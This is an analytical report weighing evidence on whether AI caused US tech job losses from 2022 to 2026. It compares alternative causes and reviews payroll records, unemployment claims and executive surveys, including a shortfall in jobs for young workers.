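The information sector's decline was fastest in the first year after the peak. It slowed for two years, then sped up again.

| Period | Jobs lost | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to November 2023 | about 160,000 | 13,000 |
| November 2023 to November 2025 | 104,000 | 4,000 |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 109,000 | 9,000 |

The figure for November 2023 comes from FRED, and those for the other years come from the sources above. Strikes by Hollywood writers and then actors explain part of the first year's loss. They covered much of the period between April and August 2023, when the sector lost 56,000 jobs, according to FRED's figures from June 2024. But by March 2024, four months after the actors' strike ended, the sector had regained only 7,000 jobs, so strikes can't explain most of the year's loss.

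Economists have proposed several causes other than AI, and each of them should have left a different pattern.

### Pandemic hiring

If companies hired too many people in 2020 and 2021, the cuts should be deepest where hiring had been fastest, and they should stop once employment returns to a normal level. The timing of the first stage fits this explanation, and so does the scale of the earlier hiring, since employment at software publishers grew 15% between 2021 and 2022.

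Overhiring does not easily explain what happened next. Software publishers kept their gains from the hiring binge, while the information sector as a whole cut more jobs than it had added. By April 2026, the sector had fewer jobs than at any time since March 2021, and Wolf Street puts its November total at 2015 levels. Correcting for overhiring gives companies no reason to cut more jobs than they added.

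A defender of the overhiring explanation could reply that the overhiring was concentrated at a few giants, which a sector total would not show. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management software company Ramp, said in an interview for *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (Herrera, 2026) that the biggest tech companies "definitely overhired during the pandemic" and that some were blaming AI for the correction. Kharazian added that AI-using firms that hadn't overhired kept growing. This explanation fits Block and Amazon better than Meta, which had already made its correction by the end of 2023.

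### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Higher rates hurt tech companies in particular, because investors in startups are paying for profits that may be ten years away. A dollar of profit in ten years is worth about 91 cents today when a safe bond pays 1%, but only about 61 cents when it pays 5% (1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = 0.61).

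If rates were the cause, hiring should have weakened from the spring of 2022, first at startups that depended on raising money. Postings did turn down that year, and startups made most of the early cuts, as Lee observed. SIEPR also cites two 2026 papers, one by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet and the other by Morgan Frank and colleagues. Both found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI (those in which AI could do or speed up many of the tasks) began to decline after the Federal Reserve changed course but before ChatGPT's release.

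Tech hiring should then have revived as interest rates came down. The Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024, when the information sector had 2,903,000 jobs, according to FRED. By November 2026 the sector had lost nearly 170,000 more. Rates never returned to their 2021 level, and Kelly Services reported that borrowing costs had spiked again by the summer of 2026. Companies that rely on loans or investors may therefore still be under pressure. High rates are a weaker explanation for job losses at the largest tech companies. Meta and Oracle borrowed heavily in 2026, but they used the money to build data centers and could have built fewer.

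### The research tax rule

A US tax law passed in 2017 made software developers more expensive to employ from 2022. Until then, a company could deduct research costs, which include most software developers' pay, from its taxable income in the year it paid them. For tax years starting in 2022 or later, companies had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and fifteen years for research abroad.

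Suppose a small software company takes in $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it would owe no federal income tax because it made no profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only 10% of the cost in the first year, because the law treats the spending as starting halfway through the year. Its taxable income would be $900,000, and at the 21% corporate rate it would owe $189,000 that it doesn't have. Laying off a developer or two would be an obvious way to find the money.

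If the company spends the same amount every year, the burden shrinks over time, because its deductions cover 30% of a year's cost in the second year, 50% in the third, and the full cost by the sixth. The rule should therefore have done the most harm in 2023, when companies paid their first full bills under it, and small American companies with revenue but little cash should have been hurt most. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, which should have helped American developers from the second half of that year.

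The timing partly fits this explanation, since 2023 was the worst year for layoffs and developer postings have grown since the rule's repeal. But postings began to fall in 2022, before those tax bills arrived, and computer systems design has kept losing jobs since the repeal. A tax on research also doesn't explain why so many recruiters lost their jobs, or why companies that do no research in the United States cut staff. The rule probably didn't start the downturn but made it worse, particularly for small software firms.

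### Offshoring

Companies can also move work to countries where pay is lower. If they are doing so, similar jobs should appear elsewhere as American jobs disappear. The best place to look for them is India, which has one of the world's largest tech workforces. That workforce grew from roughly 5 million people in early 2022 to about 5.8 million in early 2025, according to Nasscom, the Indian industry's trade association. The US information sector was shrinking during those years.

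However, Indian hiring slowed at the same time as American hiring. By Nasscom's count, India's tech industry added about 450,000 jobs in the year to March 2022, 60,000 in the year to March 2024 and 126,000 in the year after that. If American companies had been moving jobs to India on a large scale, hiring there should have sped up as they cut staff at home. Large employers in India have also cut jobs. Tata Consultancy Services announced 12,000 layoffs in July 2025, as O'Brien reported, and Cognizant's cuts in 2026 were mostly in India.

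Oracle's annual reports show that it had about 58,000 employees in the United States and 104,000 abroad in May 2025, and about 49,000 and 92,000 a year later. It cut its American staff by 16% and its staff abroad by 12%. Offshoring may explain why some companies cut more deeply in the United States than elsewhere, but it can't explain a downturn that also reached India.

The tax rule should have slowed offshoring, since companies still have to spread the cost of foreign research over fifteen years. The disadvantage grew after July 2025, because companies could again deduct the cost of domestic research immediately.

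### AI and the job losses of 2026

AI can't have been the main cause of the first stage. Software postings were falling for months before ChatGPT existed, and the programming tools on sale in 2022 mostly suggested the next few lines of code. SIEPR describes AI's abilities that year as very limited and considers direct effects on hiring more plausible from 2024, once the models had improved and more companies were using them. Few employers can have been planning around AI's future abilities in early 2022.

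That argument applies only to the early losses, and a downturn can begin for one reason and continue for another. By 2026 most of the original causes should have been fading. Companies had had three years to correct their pandemic hiring, interest rates were below their peak, and Congress had reversed the tax rule. Yet the information sector lost jobs about twice as fast as in the previous two years, so there was probably a new cause. By then, AI agents could complete programming work that would take a person hours.

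AI is an obvious possible cause of the losses, but companies also redirected money to data centers, and the wider economy was weak. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and BLS lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 in total, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). More than half of the information sector's losses in the year to October were in telecommunications, film and broadcasting. CEPR suspects AI is hurting film because people spend more time watching AI-made material. That would be market disruption, like Chegg's, and has little to do with engineers.

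The monthly pattern doesn't follow AI's progress closely either. The information sector lost 21,000 jobs in August 2026, 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October, then gained 1,000 in November, while AI tools kept improving. Two months are too few to establish that the losses have ended, especially with another correction due, but if ever better software were steadily replacing workers, the decline should be smoother.

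Unemployment figures also count against a large effect from AI so far. If AI were taking over work across the economy, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations most exposed to it. SIEPR found that since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But these groups are so broad that a serious loss of work among a few hundred thousand programmers or support agents might not be visible in the figures.

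## Payroll and unemployment-claims records: which workers are affected

Records of individual workers can show job losses that an average for a fifth of the workforce can hide. They also allow a test of Chakrabarti's claim that AI is displacing high earners. Two American studies from 2026 used such records. One used company payrolls and found a shortfall in jobs for people aged 22 to 25, who are rarely high earners. The other used unemployment claims and found more job loss among college graduates in occupations exposed to AI. Neither reported how much the people who lost jobs had earned.

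### How the studies measure exposure

Payroll records don't show whether AI took over anyone's work, so researchers score each worker's occupation by how much of the work AI could do. Both studies use scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and universities published in 2024. Human raters and a language model judged about 19,000 work tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 if it couldn't help that much. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with important tasks counting for more.

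*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a casino cashier whose three equally important tasks score 1, 0.5 and 0. The occupation's score is the average, 0.5. Computer programmers score 0.95, one of the highest results.

These scores measure what AI could do, not what employers use it for. Both studies therefore also measure actual use, by counting how often people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do each occupation's tasks. However, Claude's users are disproportionately in technology.

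The researchers then sort workers into groups by exposure and compare the groups before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the groups moved together before the release and separated after it, AI is one possible cause. There are others, because exposed jobs differ from the rest in many ways. For example, they are mostly office jobs, and more of them require a degree.

### A shortfall among young workers

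*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll processor whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and workers into six groups by age.

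They found no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure comes from comparing those two changes:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

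Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Older workers in these jobs did much better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups growing by about 10%.

The paper also compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. The second column of results adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

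| Age | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Gap after allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the 17.9-point gap is clearly larger than chance could produce. The 9.1-point gap is borderline, and none of the gaps for older workers can be distinguished from zero.

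The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Layoff trackers don't record jobs that companies never fill, so this study can't support any part of the 828,622 figure, even if AI caused the whole shortfall.

The shortfall is also small compared with total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. If employment among these young workers had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the sample would have had at most 1.2% more jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012). The effect is much more serious for people leaving college than for workers overall.

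### Young software developers

Software developers were the best-known example in the study's first version, published in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak to July 2025. The new version charts developers and customer-service workers separately, and young workers in both occupations are still among the groups whose employment has declined.

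But the overall result changes little when developers are left out. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 19.3 points. It falls only to 19.0 points without all computer occupations, and to 16.6 without technology firms. This is evidence against explaining the gap solely by the tech industry's slump or by the research tax rule that made developers more expensive. The 19% figure describes young people in many kinds of office work, so it isn't a measure of tech job losses.

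Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most direct evidence that AI played a role comes from how people use Claude. They separated conversations where someone hands over a task, such as formatting a document, from those where someone works through a problem or learns with the chatbot's help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common, by about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in how common it was. It didn't fall significantly in occupations where people mostly used AI as a helper. Interest rates or a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

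The paper suggests that AI is better at textbook knowledge than at knowledge people pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, while experienced engineers have both kinds. This would explain why age matters so much, but the evidence is weak, because the link between textbook knowledge and falling employment is no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for education.

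### Shocks to individual firms

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs might fall because of trouble at particular companies. For example, firms sensitive to interest rates might employ many of these workers. If rates rose and those firms hired fewer people of every kind, a simple comparison of occupations would wrongly suggest that AI caused the decline.

Earlier versions of the study dealt with this by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month. A cut that falls equally on all of a firm's occupations doesn't affect the comparison, which measures only the difference between the firm's more exposed and less exposed jobs. The estimated decline for young workers was 13% with data through July 2025 and 16% with data through September 2025.

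The August 2026 version no longer leads with those estimates. It uses an improved method for matching job titles to occupations and fills in some of the titles that had been missing for about 30% of the sample. After those changes, the within-firm results still point to a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision varies with the firms included. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, acknowledges that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

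The figures of 13%, 16% and 19% therefore can't be compared directly. By the simpler measure the authors now use, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a smaller increase than the three headline figures suggest. The loss of the firm-level result also matters, because it was the best evidence against the view that conditions at particular companies explained the shortfall.

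### Interest rates and the start date

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether occupations' past sensitivity to interest rates explained the 17.9-point gap. Accounting for it reduced the gap only to 17.8 points. This is a weak test for office workers, because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, which may have reacted differently from the software industry in 2022. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the gap continued to widen through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

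The start date is a harder problem, because the payroll records also show the early decline that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found in exposed occupations. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs during the first months of the pandemic, when office workers could work from home and restaurants were closed. That advantage peaked in mid-2020 and had disappeared by November 2022.

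Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal does not explain the whole decline. Exposed workers lost about another 17 points after reaching that level, which took them well below their position in 2018 and 2019.

This is a good argument against the pandemic as the whole explanation, but the timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Exposed workers lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 points in the 43 months after it. That is about 0.45 points a month before and 0.40 after, so on average the decline didn't speed up when generative AI arrived. Reopening restaurants could have caused the first decline and AI the second. It's possible that AI's effect began just as the effect of reopening ended, but it would be a coincidence.

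SIEPR reports that when the authors added controls to an earlier version, the decline in entry-level employment wasn't notable until 2024. A decline starting in 2024 fits what AI could do at the time much better than one starting in late 2022. If the 2024 date is right, AI may have caused much of the shortfall since then but little of it before.

### Is it exposure or education?

Critics also question what an exposure score measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with five other scores, and young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% under each one. The result doesn't depend on Eloundou's raters, but all the scores could share a flaw if they mostly identify jobs for graduates.

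The result is most vulnerable to differences in education between occupations. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. Allowing for the share of graduates cuts the gap for young workers in half, as the table shows. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap shrinks from 19.3 points to 5.9, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The larger figure is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, because allowing for education then removes part of AI's own effect. The smaller figure is better if graduates had a hard time for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The paper treats the two as a range. Remote work is another possible explanation, since it makes training beginners harder. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure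 and junior hiring, but in ADP's records most of the gap remains after allowing for it.

ADP's clients may also differ from other employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and the second figure could be chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. Those industries include most tech companies, so the disagreement is less serious for tech than for the country as a whole. (ADP also supports the authors' lab financially, and it may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.)

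A separate study by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used government employment records. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Tucker found early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trend may have begun earlier. This makes it unlikely that the shortfall among young workers is peculiar to ADP's clients.

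### Companies and workers that actually use AI

Another approach looks at which firms use AI instead of relying on exposure scores. Ramp, the expense-management company, can see what its customers spend on AI. Herrera reports that Ramp's 2026 study covered more than 21,000 US firms. Over two years, the heaviest AI spenders increased their staff by 10% and their entry-level hiring by 12%, while the bottom two-thirds of adopters had no growth in headcount.

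This result and the payroll result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, and the other shrinks to 80. The adopter has added jobs, but the companies have lost 10 between them. Brynjolfsson made this objection when Ramp published its study.

The heaviest spenders were also smaller companies that may have been growing anyway. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Herrera that many of them were already growing fast and grew even faster after adopting AI. The faster growth is some evidence that AI contributed, but a company expecting rapid growth might buy AI tools and hire people for the same reason. SIEPR adds that Ramp's customers are not a representative sample and lean toward technology firms. Ramp also has a commercial interest in finding that AI spending goes with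 growth, because it sells its services to companies that spend money. These limitations don't make Ramp's numbers wrong, but the numbers can't show what happened to workers at companies that lost business.

National registers follow nearly everyone who has a job. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked such records to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an American study that also found no clear link between AI and overall employment.

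The Danish surveys took place in late 2023 and late 2024, when most workers were using chatbots rather than agents that could finish a long programming task alone. Denmark also had a different labor market and no comparable concentration of large technology companies. The study is good evidence that ordinary chatbot use did not quickly lead to job losses, but its data are too early to show AI's part in the layoffs of 2026.

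### Unemployment claims in California

Payroll and register studies count people in jobs, but Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research center, studied people who had lost theirs. When Californians apply for unemployment benefits, they choose their last occupation from a list. The researchers matched those occupations to exposure scores and followed monthly claims from 2019 to May 2026, leaving out the surge during the pandemic. They call an occupation highly exposed if its score is in the top quarter (0.49 or above).

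Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of statewide claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, but the study found no statistically significant increase. Later updates haven't changed this finding. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows that claims from highly exposed jobs fell by 1.3% in October 2026, to about 49,800 a month on a three-month average.

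Unemployment claims among people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They had fallen to about 16,000 by May 2026, still above the level before the pandemic. Claims rose less among graduates in jobs with little exposure.

Claims from highly exposed workers also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area and remained higher there than in the rest of the state. Claims rose similarly in 2023 in the information and professional-services industries, which include most tech companies. These increases are the best evidence in either study that established tech workers lost jobs, rather than that young people failed to find them.

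The timing makes it hard to attribute most of the rise in claims to AI. Graduates' claims peaked eight months after ChatGPT's release, soon after the worst months of tech layoffs, and then fell while AI improved. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people filing claims began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues accept that the end of pandemic hiring probably explains the initial rise. They think it explains less well why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026, and AI is a more plausible cause of those later claims. Even so, one would expect the most claims in the Bay Area whether AI was replacing people or tech companies had hired too many.

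To check whether their method could detect AI layoffs, the researchers picked six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" cuts. Claims linked to those employers had been around 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs. Highly exposed workers were overrepresented among the claimants. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The claims data therefore do capture large layoffs in exposed jobs. But the researchers chose the companies partly on the basis of their own explanations, so the test can't show that AI caused the layoffs.

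Another weakness is that some occupation codes are very broad. One covers fifteen occupations, with exposure scores ranging from 0.80 for bookkeepers to 0.18 for stock clerks. Its average is 0.53, so a stock clerk who files under that code counts as highly exposed. Mistakes like this obscure the difference between the groups and could hide a modest effect of AI.

### Why one study points to the young and the other to graduates

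In the California study, unemployment claims from jobs highly exposed to AI rose by similar proportions in every age group charted. *New report claims AI is leading to job layoffs* (Hale, 2026) presented the findings as a warning for older, more educated tech workers, but the study supports only the part about education.

The tracker leaves people aged 16 to 25 off its charts because there are too few of them for reliable figures. This is almost exactly the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the shortfall. Many young people don't qualify for benefits because they haven't worked long enough, and graduates who were never hired can't file a claim for losing a job.

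The two kinds of record therefore pick up different events.

| What happens | Payroll headcount | Unemployment claims |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops filling a junior job | Falls | No change |
| A company lays off an engineer, who applies for benefits | Falls | Rise |
| A company lays off an engineer, who starts a new job within days | Falls, unless the new employer is in the sample | Usually no change |
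| An employee quits and the company leaves the job empty | Falls | No change |

Payroll headcounts reflect both reduced hiring and layoffs, but they don't show why someone left. That could explain why the studies seem to conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer people were leaving exposed jobs, while Hyman and colleagues found more unemployment claims from some of those jobs. Suppose that in a normal year 25 of every 100 employees quit and 5 are laid off. In a bad year, people are more reluctant to quit, so only 18 do, while 8 are laid off. Total departures fall from 30 to 26 even though layoffs rise by 60%.

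The payroll study also follows only firms that survived the whole period, so it misses workers whose startups closed. California had more tech jobs to lose than most states. The payroll records fit that explanation, as employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South.

Claims data also miss unemployed people who don't apply for benefits. Nearly three-quarters of unemployed Americans in 2022 hadn't applied, according to Fortune. Many of them had quit or were looking for a first job, so the share who don't apply is lower among people who are laid off, as the six employers suggest. Still, job losses could have risen somewhat even if claims stayed flat.

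Neither study covers freelancers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on an online work platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. It also cites a study that found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine-learning programming. Companies can stop using freelancers without announcing it, so AI's first effects may have been larger on freelancers than on employees.

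### What the records show about high earners

Exposure to AI is a poor guide to what a person earns. Exposed occupations pay more on average, but the most exposed fifth in the payroll study includes receptionists, bank tellers and telemarketers as well as chief executives and software developers, so a finding about "exposed workers" covers all of these jobs.

Age is a slightly better guide, since people usually earn more as they gain experience. Employment in exposed jobs grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49, when it should have fallen among experienced workers if AI were displacing high earners on a large scale. This is the strongest evidence here against Chakrabarti's claim as a general statement, although an average over so many occupations could hide losses among senior engineers at a few large companies.

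The California findings are more favorable to the claim. More college graduates from exposed jobs in the Bay Area have been filing for unemployment benefits, and these people probably earned well. But their earnings are inferred from education and location, because the tracker breaks claims down by age, education, gender, industry, ethnicity and region, and not by previous earnings. The state must have that information, since benefits depend on it, so a direct test should be possible.

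Such a test would need care, because high earners have less reason to apply for unemployment benefits. California pays at most $450 a week, which is half the pay of someone who earned $900 a week but only 12% of the pay of someone who earned $200,000 a year, or about $3,850 a week.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined pay to find out whether AI was holding down wages. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Young new hires' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Both differences were small compared with the change in employment. But base pay excludes bonuses and stock, which can be a large part of what a company like Meta pays an engineer, so a cut in the pay of the best-paid people might not show up in the records.

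Software developers were a partial exception. For a time after ChatGPT's release, pay for those aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than pay for their older colleagues. One explanation the authors offer is that companies mainly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which would raise average pay among those who remained even if nobody got a raise.

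## Surveys of executives and of laid-off workers

Neither payroll records nor unemployment claims show why a company cut a job. Researchers can ask the executives who decide, and most of them said around the end of 2025 that AI hadn't changed how many people they employed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, combined surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US organization, published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in March. (A lower figure of about 80% also circulates. An early version by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) used it for firms where AI had changed neither employment nor productivity.)

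### The question and the answers

Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. About 1,000 American firms, 2,500 German firms and 602 Australian firms took part, and the rest were British. The firms answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so "the past three years" covers almost exactly the time since ChatGPT's release.

The researchers asked executives how AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". Executives could choose no effect, or an increase or decrease of either less than 5% or more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted changes of less than 5% as 2.5% and larger changes as 7.5%.

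| Country | Firms reporting no effect | Average effect, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | −0.1% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.05% |
| All four | more than 90% | 0.0% | −0.7% |

The executives expected more change over the next three years, although 63% still expected none. About 26% thought AI would reduce their staff. In Britain, the expected loss grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% within a year. A small group of British firms that expected cuts planned to make about two-thirds of them by hiring fewer people.

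Yotzov and colleagues translate the 0.7% into 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. That probably understates what the executives forecast, because the average weights each country by its number of responses, and Germany had more than twice as many as the United States. The American forecast alone would mean about 1.9 million fewer jobs if it held for all roughly 159 million US jobs.

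Employees were more optimistic. In a separate survey of about 3,000 Americans, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. But the survey covered only people with jobs, so it left out anyone AI had put out of work.

### Why few firms report an effect while tech layoffs rise

According to SIEPR, only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey of US businesses report any effect of AI on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so it can miss large layoffs if they happen at a few big companies.

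Here is an example with invented numbers. An economy has 950 ordinary companies with 100 employees each and five tech companies with 1,000 each, for a total of 100,000 employees. AI leads each tech company to lay off a tenth of its staff and changes nothing elsewhere.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies reporting no effect, each counted equally | 99.5% |
| Companies reporting no effect, weighted by employees | 95% |
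| Average effect on employment | −0.5% |
| Layoffs in a complete tracker | 500 |

All four results are correct, but a headline about the first would sound like a denial of the last.

Yotzov and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they weighted the American, British and German answers by employment. They counted firms equally only in Australia. But weighting helps only if the large companies answer. A random sample of 100 of the invented companies would have a 57% chance of including none of the five tech companies. The survey's sample of about 1,000 American firms may or may not include one like Meta or Amazon.

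The tech industry would have little weight in even a perfectly representative sample, because the US information sector has about 2.7 million jobs, or 1.7% of the total. If AI had led every company in that sector to cut staff, and no company elsewhere, 98% of the employment-weighted answers would still be "no effect".

The American average of −0.09% is small, but applied to 159 million jobs it is a net loss of about 140,000, twice the 71,825 cuts that employers attributed to AI from 2023 through 2025 in Challenger's count. The estimate is very rough, and would be much lower if executives who reported a small decrease typically meant 1% rather than 2.5%. Still, the survey is consistent with AI having caused all the layoffs that employers had blamed on it by then. Unless tech companies were badly underrepresented, it is not consistent with AI having caused all 828,622 tech job losses, even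 though that count is worldwide.

British executives in information and communications, the sector that includes most tech companies, reported an average job loss from AI of only 0.2% over three years. This is some evidence against a large effect in tech, though the figure for software firms alone could be higher.

Employers attributed nearly twice as many job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the previous three years combined, and the executives had answered before almost all of the 2026 cuts. Their answers are therefore good evidence about the layoffs of 2023 to 2025 but very little evidence about those of 2026.

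### How much executives can know

A finance chief knows how many people the company employs, but has to guess how many it would have employed without AI. If a manager decides not to replace an analyst who leaves, because the rest of the team now uses a chatbot, the finance chief may see only a slightly smaller payroll and report no effect from AI. An executive could also make the opposite mistake and attribute to AI a cut that the company would have made anyway.

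Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents' reliability by showing that executives' forecasts of sales and employment correlated with results a year later. In one test with about 40,000 observations, firms that expected employment to grow 10 percentage points faster than at other firms saw it grow about 5 points faster. This shows that executives know something about their future staffing, but it doesn't test whether they can separate AI's effect from other causes of changes in headcount.

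The executives also volunteered to take part. Not paying them helps keep out impostors, who are common in paid online surveys, but executives who answer a central bank's questions every month may differ from those who don't. The results also exclude companies that have closed or haven't opened yet. However, an executive answering a central bank has less reason to impress investors than one announcing layoffs.

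### Newer surveys and failed forecasts

Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their questions twice a year from 2026. The Federal Reserve's regional banks have asked similar questions more recently. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that, in the New York Fed's regional survey, more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers were using AI by 2026, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier. Layoffs were still uncommon. Retraining was the main response, while some firms had cut back hiring and others had added people to help them use AI, according to a New York Fed passage quoted in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*.

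AI use rose steeply in a year without widespread layoffs, at least around New York. This extends the evidence into 2026, but most of the firms surveyed aren't tech companies, and only a small share of their employees use AI much.

British figures are similar. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites an official survey in which 23% of firms used AI. Of those, 4% had reduced headcount, or about 1% of all firms.

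Executives' plans are less reliable than their reports of what they have already done. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, 13% of service firms using AI planned to lay people off because of it in the next six months, while only 1% reported having done so that year, according to Fortune (2025). About 13% had also expected layoffs a year earlier, so most of those plans were not carried out. More firms had reduced hiring than had laid people off. Liberty Street Economics reported that about 12% of those firms had hired fewer people because of AI, mostly for jobs that require a college degree.

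*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of finance chiefs and found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term. But larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller firms expected modest gains. The main survey had 603 responses, and a supplementary one had 145, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). If large companies make the cuts they expect, surveys that count firms equally will become even more misleading.

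### Hiring and layoffs together in Israel

The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) covers some of what a layoff tracker leaves out, because it asked the same companies about hiring and resignations as well as layoffs. The authority is the government agency that supports Israel's tech industry. In late June 2026 it surveyed 289 high-tech companies, which together have about 130,000 employees.

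On average, companies hired the equivalent of 8.0% of their staff in the first half of the year and laid off 2.8%. Another 4.3% resigned. Using the formula for net employment change:

8.0% − 2.8% − 4.3% = +0.9%

At companies with 130,000 employees, those rates would mean 10,400 hires, 3,640 layoffs and 5,590 resignations, for a net gain of 1,170 jobs. Even a complete layoff tracker would show only the layoffs, so readers might reasonably conclude that the industry was shrinking.

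The calculation isn't exact, because each average leaves out companies that reported no turnover of that kind. Since 81% of companies had layoffs and 94% had hires and resignations, including the others would raise the net gain to about 1.2% if they were of average size. Official figures that the agency cites suggest that high-tech employment grew faster, by about 7%, to 424,000 in the first quarter. That may be growth over a full year, and some of it may have come from young startups outside the sample.

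Software companies laid off 6.6% of their staff, much more than the average, while hardware companies laid off 1.1%. The agency doesn't publish software companies' hiring and resignation rates. If both matched the industry average, software companies shrank by 2.9% in six months, but they may have hired more people to replace those they laid off. Most companies planning layoffs for the second half of the year also planned to hire, and the agency suggests that some are replacing experienced employees with people who have AI skills.

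Companies with 50 to 200 employees also cut a larger share of their staff (8.7%) than companies with more than 2,000 (1.6%). Trackers are most likely to miss layoffs at the smaller companies.

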